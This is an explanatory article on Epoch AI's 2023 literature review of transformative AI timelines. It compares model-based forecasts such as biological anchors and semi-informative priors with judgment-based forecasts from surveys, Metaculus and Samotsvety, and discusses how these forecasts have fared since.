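# Epoch AI's 2023 literature review of transformative AI timelines

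## What the review set out to do and which forecasts it chose

Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) compares ten forecasts of when artificial intelligence will change the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It combines five forecasts from explicit models into one with a median of 2089, and five based on people's judgment into another with a median of 2045. The authors worked at the research group Epoch AI, then called Epoch, which published the review on its site on 17 January 2023. On 27 January they posted a summary on two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong.

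### The terms

"Transformative AI" (TAI) was the preferred term of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding in 2016 how much to spend on the risks of AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or bigger. This leaves a lot to individual judgement, so he added a longer definition that a system could meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that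 drives the transition itself. A later Open Philanthropy report gives a numerical definition preferred by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, AI that makes gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Karnofsky pointed out that TAI need not be AGI. A system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technology enough to be transformative while lacking many human abilities. AGI could also exist for some years before world output grows by 20% a year. Epoch AI still treated forecasts of AGI and TAI together, but warned readers that the combined figures mix forecasts of slightly different things.

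In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year transformative AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so each is the chance that transformative AI has arrived by that year. The median is 2050, where the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The forecaster puts 40% on it arriving between 2030 and 2050, and 20% on it arriving after 2100 or never. The median can differ from the mode, the most likely single year, which is often earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles from around the start of 2026 that confused the two. They compared the group's old most likely year with its newer medians and reported the difference as a change of mind.

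Forecasters can reach such numbers by taking an inside view or an outside view. An inside view uses the details of the case, such as how fast computing power is growing and how quickly algorithms are improving. An outside view uses base rates, such as how often comparable research projects have succeeded or how often the economy's growth rate has shifted. Roodman, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky with arguing that people should use outside views to challenge their inside views.

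### Three aims

Epoch AI wanted to collect the influential estimates and briefly explain each method, so that readers could decide which to believe. It also wanted to summarise each estimate as a distribution over arrival dates and report how much its own staff trusted each one.

Epoch staff rated their trust in each model by estimating how likely it was that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate. For each forecaster or group, they estimated how likely it was that the forecaster was well calibrated on this problem, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. These ratings don't measure when staff expected TAI to arrive. A staff member could put most of their trust in one model and still, considering everything they knew, expect TAI ten years before that model's median. The review states that the weights need not match anyone's "all-things-considered"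 timeline and should not be taken as exact credences, so 2089 and 2045 are not Epoch's forecasts. Epoch presented the review as descriptive and as a starting point for further reading, and the full version included a tool that let readers enter their own weights.

### Models and judgments

A model-based forecast is the output of an explicit model with stated assumptions and inputs. A judgment-based forecast is what a person or group says after weighing everything they know, without such a model. Epoch AI separated the two because they "roughly correspond" to forming a prior and forming a posterior, which in Bayesian reasoning are the probabilities someone holds before and after taking in some piece of evidence. A model's output depends only on the inputs and assumptions its builder chose, so it is a sensible place to start. A person can then adjust for whatever the model leaves out, including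 doubts about the model.

Cotra built one of the five models, and two years later she published a personal timeline that started from that model and updated it with new evidence. This overlap suggests a problem with averaging all ten forecasts, which would count her model once directly, again through her own judgment, and perhaps again through other forecasters who had read it.

The term "posterior" fits surveys of AI researchers less well. Karnofsky complained in 2016 that most respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff, with little attempt to break the question into parts.

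The model-based forecasts were:

- Cotra's biological anchors, which estimates the computing power needed for TAI from brains and evolution (inside view)
- Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which treats AI research as a run of so far unsuccessful trials (outside view)
- an insights-based model, which extrapolates the rate of important discoveries (outside view)
- a model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer (inside view)
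- "Phase transitions and AGI", which starts from past jumps in economic growth (outside view)

The judgment-based forecasts were:

- a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts
- the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform
- a forecast by Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records
- Cotra's personal timeline
- Karnofsky's personal timeline

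### What the selection rule left out

Epoch AI's review included forecasts that came with a fairly detailed explanation and were easy to summarise as probabilities. It included individuals' timelines only if they were both explicit and influential. The review lists two omissions, and a reader soon raised a third.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, missed out because he had explained his forecast less fully. It was a very short one. According to the AI Futures Project, where he now works, his median for AGI was 2029 in 2021 and had dropped to 2027 by December 2022, a month before the review. The earliest median among the ten that Epoch did include was 2039. (By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved to the end of 2030.)

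David Roodman's growth model missed out for a different reason: Epoch AI classed it as influential work without an explicit forecast. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that span the economy has tended to grow faster the larger it got. Write *Y* for output and suppose that its growth rate is *sY^B*, with *s* and *B* both positive. Then output follows

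*Y(t)* ∝ (*T* − *t*)^(−1/*B*),

which goes to infinity at a finite date *T*. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that plagues and booms could throw history off the smooth curve, and still got an explosion almost every time. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

Roodman took the infinite output, which is impossible, as a sign that such a system is unstable and could collapse as well as take off, not as a prediction. He also found that growth since 1990 had been slower than the model predicts from earlier history. The equation does not include AI, so deriving a TAI timeline from it requires assuming that AI will drive the acceleration.

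That is a real gap, but Epoch included two models with a similar one. The brain emulation model forecasts only when emulating a brain will become feasible, not when TAI will arrive. The phase-transition model forecasts the next jump in growth, and someone has to estimate separately the chance that AI causes it. By the same standard, Epoch could have included Roodman's model too. On his smooth curve, output rises from about $500 trillion ten years before the explosion to $30.7 quadrillion one year before, and growth on a curve that steep passes Cotra's 20–30% a year around 2040. The omission matters because one of the review's main findings is that outside-view models give later dates than inside-view ones, and Roodman's is an outside-view model with an early date.

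### The question about markets

On 30 January 2023 Ozzie Gooen, a reader on the EA Forum, asked whether the review had drawn on any market data. Gooen wrote that investors' apparent lack of concern was the main argument he saw for TAI being at least 30 years away. Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of TAI timelines*, answered that deriving a full probability distribution from real interest rates requires several further assumptions, such as how growth would change after TAI, and that as far as he knew nobody had done it. Gooen then asked for something more modest, such as a bound putting the probability of TAI by 2030 under 10%. Sevilla thought someone could derive even the full distribution by plugging in the numbers, and pointed to an essay from the same month.

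In that essay Chow, Halperin and Mazlish started from a standard equation for the real interest rate:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it; *g* is expected growth; and *σ* is how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. People who expect to become rich or die soon have little reason to save, so lenders can charge more. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The essay concluded that markets put a very low probability on TAI within ten years.

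Sevilla's caution still holds, because Chow and colleagues calculated an interest rate from a timeline. Inferring a timeline from a rate is harder, since many different timelines would produce the same rate. They used Cotra's probabilities and assumed 30% growth if TAI goes well and a 15% chance that it ends in extinction. This gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world with no prospect of TAI. They said they could not derive exact numbers from market rates.

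It has since become unclear whether expecting TAI should raise or lower interest rates. In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their AGI date earlier. On the simple equation, news of faster progress should push yields up. Investors may have lowered their growth expectations or their fear of catastrophe, or they may expect the gains to go to wealthy people who save a lot; Andrews and Farboodi could not tell which. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper with a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11%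 while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. If that can happen, a low interest rate is poor evidence that TAI is far off. Leaving markets out of the 2023 review looks like the right decision, although a paragraph explaining why would have helped.

### Which way the sample leans

The review left out Kokotajlo's forecast and Roodman's model, each of which would have made its results earlier. It also left out market data, which, as people read it in 2023, would have made the results later. These known omissions suggest that any skew in the sample is toward later dates.

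Less obviously, the selection also depended on who writes detailed, probabilistic forecasts in the first place. People who think TAI is remote seldom write long reports about its date. In a 2016 post, Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng as suggesting that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said he had found no systematic argument for that view. Epoch's rule would have excluded a remark like Ng's. Four of the ten forecasts came from three people at Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority partly because it thought TAI might come within twenty years.

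Attempts to measure this effect are old and rough. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) compared public statements with surveys and found that their medians differed by less than a decade. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports a larger gap, with researchers working on AGI giving dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Optimists may be drawn to AGI research, or people who work on it may know more, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

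I think the review's judgment-based forecasts probably lean early relative to informed opinion at large, while its model-based forecasts, excluding Roodman's, probably lean late.

A lean of this kind isn't necessarily an error. In 2021, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2060, partly because he discounted the views of people in AI safety, who he assumed were selected for short timelines. He moved his median to 2050 in July 2022, after AI systems beat his expectations on two benchmarks, and had moved it to 2035 by January 2026.

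### Reception

On 8 February 2023, Lizka, who curated posts for the EA Forum, selected the review for its readers. Lizka wrote that arguments about timelines were scattered across many places and that a synthesis was very useful. Lizka also praised the weighting tool and the summaries for flagging weak points, such as the 17% response rate of the AI Impacts survey. Lizka would have liked to know how independent the ten forecasts were of one another, and thought that discussions of timelines in general focused too much on dates and too little on what to do about them.

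## The forecasts built on explicit models

The five models nearly agree about the near future: none gives transformative AI more than an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. They come apart over the rest of the century. By 2100 the two inside-view models stand at 78% and 88%, and the three outside-view models between 15% and 21%. Epoch AI gave these figures, interpolating where a model's author had not supplied one:

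| Model | View | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Inside | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Outside | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | Outside | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |

### Extrapolating the inputs

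*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knows how many a transformative system needs, but nature has already produced general intelligence, and biology suggests several ways to guess the cost. By Epoch AI's summary the guesses run from about 10^24 FLOP, the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52, the high end of the evolution anchor. There are six:

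- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime.
- The evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains performed between the first animals with neurons and modern humans.
- The genome anchor assumes a system with about as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a system that runs on roughly as much computation as a brain, and that needs as much training as present-day networks would need at that size.

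Cotra put most weight on the neural network anchors. She assumed that a transformative system would use about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", a second of thinking at human speed. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for clumsier design. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost is then

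Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP^α*

Here *F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and *α* describe how quickly the need for training data grows as networks get bigger. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how long the system has to act before it gets a useful signal about whether it did well. For predicting the next word of a text, the horizon is about a second. For a customer service call it is a few minutes at most, and Cotra guessed much less, since the system mostly has to learn to produce sensible English. But for some abilities that matter for a transformative system, such as long-term planning, a useful signal may take years. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Depending on *H*, her median estimate of the compute required ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

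Even at the low end, the model would need about 30 million years of subjective experience, compared with a couple of decades for a person. This figure comes from dividing 10^31 by 10^16, which gives 10^15 subjective seconds.

Cotra combined the six anchors into one probability distribution over the FLOP required. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of them are too low. The 10% matters because readers often treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) argues that the estimate behind this anchor could be wrong by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

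The second half of the model projects how much computation a developer could afford each year. Training budgets grow, the price of computation falls, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplied together, these trends give the growth in effective compute. The model's probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the affordable amount. That share grows as the affordable amount passes 10^30 and then 10^35, and it reaches 50% in 2052.

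In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco collected the alternatives to that date that Cotra considered defensible. Her most conservative plausible median was about 2090 and her most aggressive about 2040. She could imagine defending a probability of anywhere from 2% to 45% for arrival by 2036. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were very much in flux and that she had concentrated on the structure.

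The best case for biological anchors is that it bounds AI timelines, which doesn't depend on its estimate of 2052. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded most of the usual objections. He agreed that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by brute trial and error on very long tasks. He also agreed that computation is probably not the only obstacle, since someone has to find suitable training data and environments, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the huge training runs unnecessary. But he was impressed by how much computation developers would be able to afford. On Cotra's projections, by about 2060 a developer could train a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take enormous amounts of computation to attempt even once. By 2100 a developer could afford as many computations as all animals in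 history have performed. Someone who expects transformative AI to take much longer has to explain what would still be missing after decades of strong incentives to find it.

This argument limits late dates better than early ones. Plentiful computation would make a very late arrival of transformative AI surprising, but a more efficient algorithm could still bring the date forward.

Anders Sandberg's model of whole brain emulation also extrapolates inputs, but for a different technology. An emulation needs fast enough hardware, a project with enough money to buy it, a scanner that can image a brain finely enough, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working simulation. Sandberg gave each component a probability distribution over its arrival date, based partly on historical data and partly on his own judgement. He then simulated many possible futures and in each took the date when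 the last component arrived. This makes the forecast later, because four independent components must each have about an 84% chance of being ready by a given year for all four to have a 50% chance. Epoch AI pointed out that the components probably aren't independent, because better scanning would speed up neuroscience. If so, and if Sandberg's individual dates are right, the median is earlier than the 2064 his model gives. The model is best used as a fallback, because emulation offers another route to machines with human abilities if machine learning stalls.

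### Starting from base rates

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, deliberately left out most of what Cotra used. He considered someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns each year only how much time, labour and computation has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asked what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI by some later year. He counted a system as AGI only if it also cost no more than a person doing the same work.

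He started with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Applied to AI, with one trial per year, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies implausibly high chances of AGI in 1956: 50% within a year and 91% within ten.

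Davidson therefore let the first-trial probability, *f*, take other values. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial becomes

1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

One way to read the formula is to suppose that the forecaster began with 1/*f* imaginary observations, exactly one of them a success. Every real failure adds one more observation and no success. (The full version has another parameter, for how quickly failures should change the forecaster's mind. Davidson preferred a value that reduces it to the formula above, and halving that value lowers the result below by less than one percentage point.)

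Take *f* = 1/300, his central value. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failed years, so the chance for the next year was 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364, or 0.27%. The chance of 16 further failures, up to the end of 2036, is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%

That leaves 4.2% for success, which is the figure in Davidson's report.

The result depends almost entirely on *f*, which Davidson had to estimate from loose comparisons. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, then lowered his estimate of *f* because he had picked successes. Developments that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest an *f* below 1/130. In a data set from AI Impacts, notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range for *f* from 1/1000 to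 1/100, which gives a probability between 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036.

His overall figure is 8%, not 4%, because a calendar year isn't the only sensible trial. If progress comes from work, a trial could be a given percentage increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If it comes from computing, a trial could be a given percentage increase in the computation behind the largest systems. Both quantities were growing fast, so many trials fall between 2020 and 2036. With *f* set at comparable central values, researcher-years give 8% and computation gives 15%. Davidson put a starting weight of 30% on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. A plain weighted average is then

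0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 8%

The full calculation also allows for a later starting date and gives more weight to the versions that assigned a higher probability to the failures so far. The result is also about 8%. His low and high settings give 1% and 18%.

Davidson concluded that decades of failure are weak evidence that AGI is far away. With *f* at 1/300, 64 failures cut the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% can't justify that estimate by citing the failures. They must have believed from the outset that the project would take hundreds or thousands of years.

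The insights-based model fits a straight line to the number of advances since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, a 1990s network design for handling sequences such as speech. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights researchers already have. If the guess allows for a very large number of missing insights, much of the probability falls centuries away, which is why the median is beyond the year 3000. Discoveries may come more slowly than the line predicts if researchers have already made the easy ones, or they may come faster with far more people and money in the field.

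The phase transitions model builds on the economist Robin Hanson's study of shifts to faster modes of production. It measures the wait for the next shift in doublings of the world economy, not in years. At 3% annual growth, the economy doubles roughly every 23 years, so it would double only about three times between 2023 and 2100. Because there are so few past shifts to learn from, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A Pareto distribution, which gives very long waits more probability, produces later dates than an exponential one.

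### Endpoints and breakthroughs

The two groups differ over whether anyone knows how much progress transformative AI requires. Cotra's anchors assume that some amount of computation between 10^24 and 10^52 FLOP is probably enough, and trends show when developers will reach it. Davidson's framework has no such threshold. As Davidson noted, it can't express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. It spreads probability fairly evenly over trials and leaves a long tail. Epoch AI interpreted such tails as futures in which transformative AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen.

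A defender of extrapolation can argue that computation, prices and budgets are measurable, that more computation has reliably produced better systems, and that ignoring this means discarding the best evidence available. A sceptic can reply that these measurements show how fast available computation is growing, while the anchors are guesses about how much transformative AI would require. The brain's computation indicates what evolution's design needs. If human engineers lack some idea that evolution found, matching the brain's operation count won't supply it, and nobody can predict when they will find it.

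The disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table, though, because Davidson described his output as a prior. A reader could begin with his 20% by 2100, then move a long way toward Cotra's forecast after looking at how AI systems have improved with scale. How far depends on how much they trust the anchors. Davidson also said that his near-term numbers were too high in one respect, because they don't account for the obvious gap between the AI systems of the time and AGI.

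### How biological anchors fared

Six years on, the forecast of 2052 looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributed the error mainly to one input. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared real trends with the assumptions in a later model by Davidson.

That later model, from 2023, extends biological anchors. Cotra had asked when a developer could afford to train one transformative system. Davidson modelled the period leading up to it, in which AI takes over a growing share of economic tasks, including AI research itself. Early automation attracts investment and speeds up research, which leads to further automation. He estimated that systems able to do all tasks would need about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than systems able to do 20% of them. According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median from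 2053 to 2043.

By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year. It grew about 10.7x a year, the product of 3.6x from more computation and 3.0x from better algorithms. (The two 3.6x figures match by coincidence.) Their estimates for budgets and hardware prices were close, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 1.3x a year. That underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and underestimated growth in computation accounts for the rest.

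Suppose the largest training run in 2020 was ten orders of magnitude short of what a transformative system needs. Growth of 3.6x a year would close the gap in 18 years, in 2038, while growth of 10.7x a year would close it in just under 10, around 2030. Neither pace can last indefinitely, because part of it comes from training budgets growing faster than the economy.

Cotra had flagged this weakness, writing in a passage Alexander quotes that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of her model's other three main components. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44. That is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a transformative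 system nobody has built. This adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction, but removing it would have closed less than a third of the gap (again on a logarithmic scale). Her source was the bigger problem, because later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the available gains, than at the frontier.

The 3x figure has some independent support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5x a year, based on how the length of tasks that models can complete grows with training computation in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families.

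Alexander's account of the correction's effect is less secure. He wrote that putting the real growth figures into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but Crox's calculation also lowered the compute requirement. Faster growth alone (about 12x a year, up from 2.5x) moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox admitted that this estimate was hard to ground in data. The lower requirement alone gives 2032, so in Davidson's model, at least, it mattered slightly more than the faster growth. The two changes together give 2028, and 2030 is the mean of a slow, a central and a fast scenario.

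Alexander partly defended Cotra's forecast. He argued that its structure was sound, since progress did come from computation and stayed measurable, but that one bad parameter made the date wrong. He thought the odder anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving roughly the answer that the most plausible anchor gives alone, though he allowed that this might be luck.

Two extreme guesses cancelling out is not evidence that the guess in the middle is right, and the middle guess has not yet been tested. Alexander checked the corrected date by noting that it matches current opinion, but AGI has not arrived, and models of this kind helped form current opinion. Cotra's uncertainty was also too narrow. Alexander noted that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. He credited Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation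 Apollo Research, with an earlier explanation, that Cotra had entered key trends such as algorithmic efficiency as single values when they should have been distributions that change over time.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method. He distrusted the anchors, and expected that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander judged that no such change of paradigm had happened by February 2026. He thought the nearest candidate, the shift around 2024 to systems that use more computation on a problem before answering, was too small to count. The shift is still a problem for a model that tracks only training computation, because it improved AI systems in a way that the model doesn't measure. Yudkowsky's expectation that transformative AI would arrive well before 2050 now looks more accurate than Cotra's forecast.

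None of this refutes the outside-view models, and the date transformative AI arrives may not refute them soon either. Biological anchors gives an 8% chance of arrival by 2030 and semi-informative priors gives 6%, so arrival by then would be almost equally unexpected under both models. Another year without AGI would also provide little evidence. If 2026 ends without it, the annual chance in Davidson's simplest version will fall only from 1/364 to 1/370.

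AI progress since these forecasts were made could show which of the two groups is more accurate, but Davidson excluded it by design. Some of it can still enter through his inputs. If computation has grown faster than he projected, more of his computation-based trials have fallen in each year, and the probability of AGI by 2036 should rise. Recent progress is a bigger challenge to the insights-based model, because algorithmic gains of 3x a year are hard to reconcile with discoveries arriving at a constant pace, although many small improvements could produce the same gains. AI has advanced a long way since 2020 without the unforeseen breakthroughs that account for the tails of the outside-view forecasts. This favours extrapolation for the progress made so far, but leaves open whether the remaining progress will be similar.

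## The forecasts built on judgment

The review's five judgment-based forecasts have medians between 2039 and 2060. Epoch AI gave these probabilities, again interpolating where a source had no figure:

| Forecast | What arrives | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
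| Metaculus | One system that passes a set of tests | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | A system that passes an adversarial Turing test | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

### Who judged, and how

AI Impacts sent its 2022 survey to 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Epoch AI warned that researchers who expect AI soon may be more willing to answer such surveys. AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some participants estimated the year by which such AI would have a given probability of existing, and others estimated the probability that it would exist by a given year.

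The Metaculus figure combines the forecasts of 314 users as of 11 October 2022. The question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single system that can pass several tests. According to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, one of these is a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.

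The first version of the review used Samotsvety's forecasts from September 2022. Four days after it was published, the team met at Epoch's request to update them (Samotsvety, 2023). Eight members forecast when someone would develop a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, called the definition imperfect and told the forecasters to follow its spirit. Epoch added the new dates, which were much earlier, to the review and attributed the change largely to the team's shift from outside-view to inside-view models.

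Each of the other two forecasts is one person's judgment. Cotra's 2022 update still relied on biological anchors, but she used a less demanding definition of "transformative" and thought it more likely that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040. Karnofsky drew on several of the models and on expert surveys. He gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The 24% by 2030 in the table is Epoch's extrapolation from his two later figures, and it seems high given his figure for 2036.

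### How much the definition matters

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined forecast, which gives a 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2116. The gap was even wider in the 2022 survey, which is the one in Epoch's table. Its median for the occupation question was 2164, more than a century later than the median Epoch used.

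The two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts' definition covers only when machines "could be built" to do the work. Respondents may have imagined deployment anyway, or they may have thought of benchmarks when they read "every task" and of surgeons and judges when they read "every occupation". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. A combined median for 2023 would lie between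 2047 and 2116.

If rewording a question can move the answer by 69 years, the 20-year gap between Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey in Epoch's table may have little to do with how fast either group expects AI to advance. A Turing test is also a poor proxy for economic change. AI could transform the economy even if judges could still tell it from a person, and a system that fooled every judge might cost too much to replace workers. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Researchers' median answer to the question about tasks became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

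### Why judgment ran earlier than the models

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were using a lot of information or reasoning that none of the five models contains. It suggested that they may have given the models' methods little or no weight, or found the reasoning plausible but preferred different inputs, and it could not tell how much each explanation contributed. Epoch thought that most were taking an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning, which would explain much of the gap between their forecasts and the models'.

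Both explanations have an example among the five. Cotra kept her model and changed its inputs, while Samotsvety moved away from outside-view models altogether. Karnofsky weighed both kinds of model and arrived at 2060, eight years later than biological anchors, and the surveyed researchers were also later, at 2059. So the judgment-based forecasts aren't consistently earlier than the inside-view models. They do consistently give a higher probability by 2100 than the outside-view models, none of which goes above 21%. The lowest judgment-based figure is Karnofsky's 67%.

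### The persuasion tournament

A different group of skilled forecasters gave much later dates at about the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting in teams. Superforecasters are people who have forecast accurately in past tournaments on shorter-term questions. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the results came out after Epoch's review.

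Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the AI forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For one question, participants forecast when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

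The tournament also gives some evidence on Epoch's second explanation, different inputs. Some of its questions covered quantities that Cotra's model needs, so Hadshar could put the superforecasters' answers into biological anchors while leaving Cotra's estimate of the required computation unchanged:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Superforecasters' inputs | about 3% | about 20% | 61% |

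Different inputs can therefore more than halve the model's probability for 2050. The superforecasters expected slower growth in affordable computation than Cotra did, which made the model's forecast later. Affordable computation has since grown much faster than Cotra assumed, so the superforecasters' inputs were further off than hers.

The same forecasters gave much lower probabilities when asked about economic growth. The superforecasters' median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100 was 75%, but their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100 was 2.75%. The experts' medians were 85% and 19%. Cotra's numerical definition of transformative AI requires growth of 20–30% a year, so by that standard the superforecasters' probability was lower than that of any of the five models, the lowest of which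 is 15% by 2100. Whether the judgment-based forecasts are earlier than the models' depends on whether the question is about what AI can do or about its economic effects.

### The same kinds of source since 2023

The median forecast on Metaculus' general AI question is now about nine years earlier than in the review, but it has not moved steadily. It was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in late October 2025. A year later it was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. By early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, about where it had been in February 2025.

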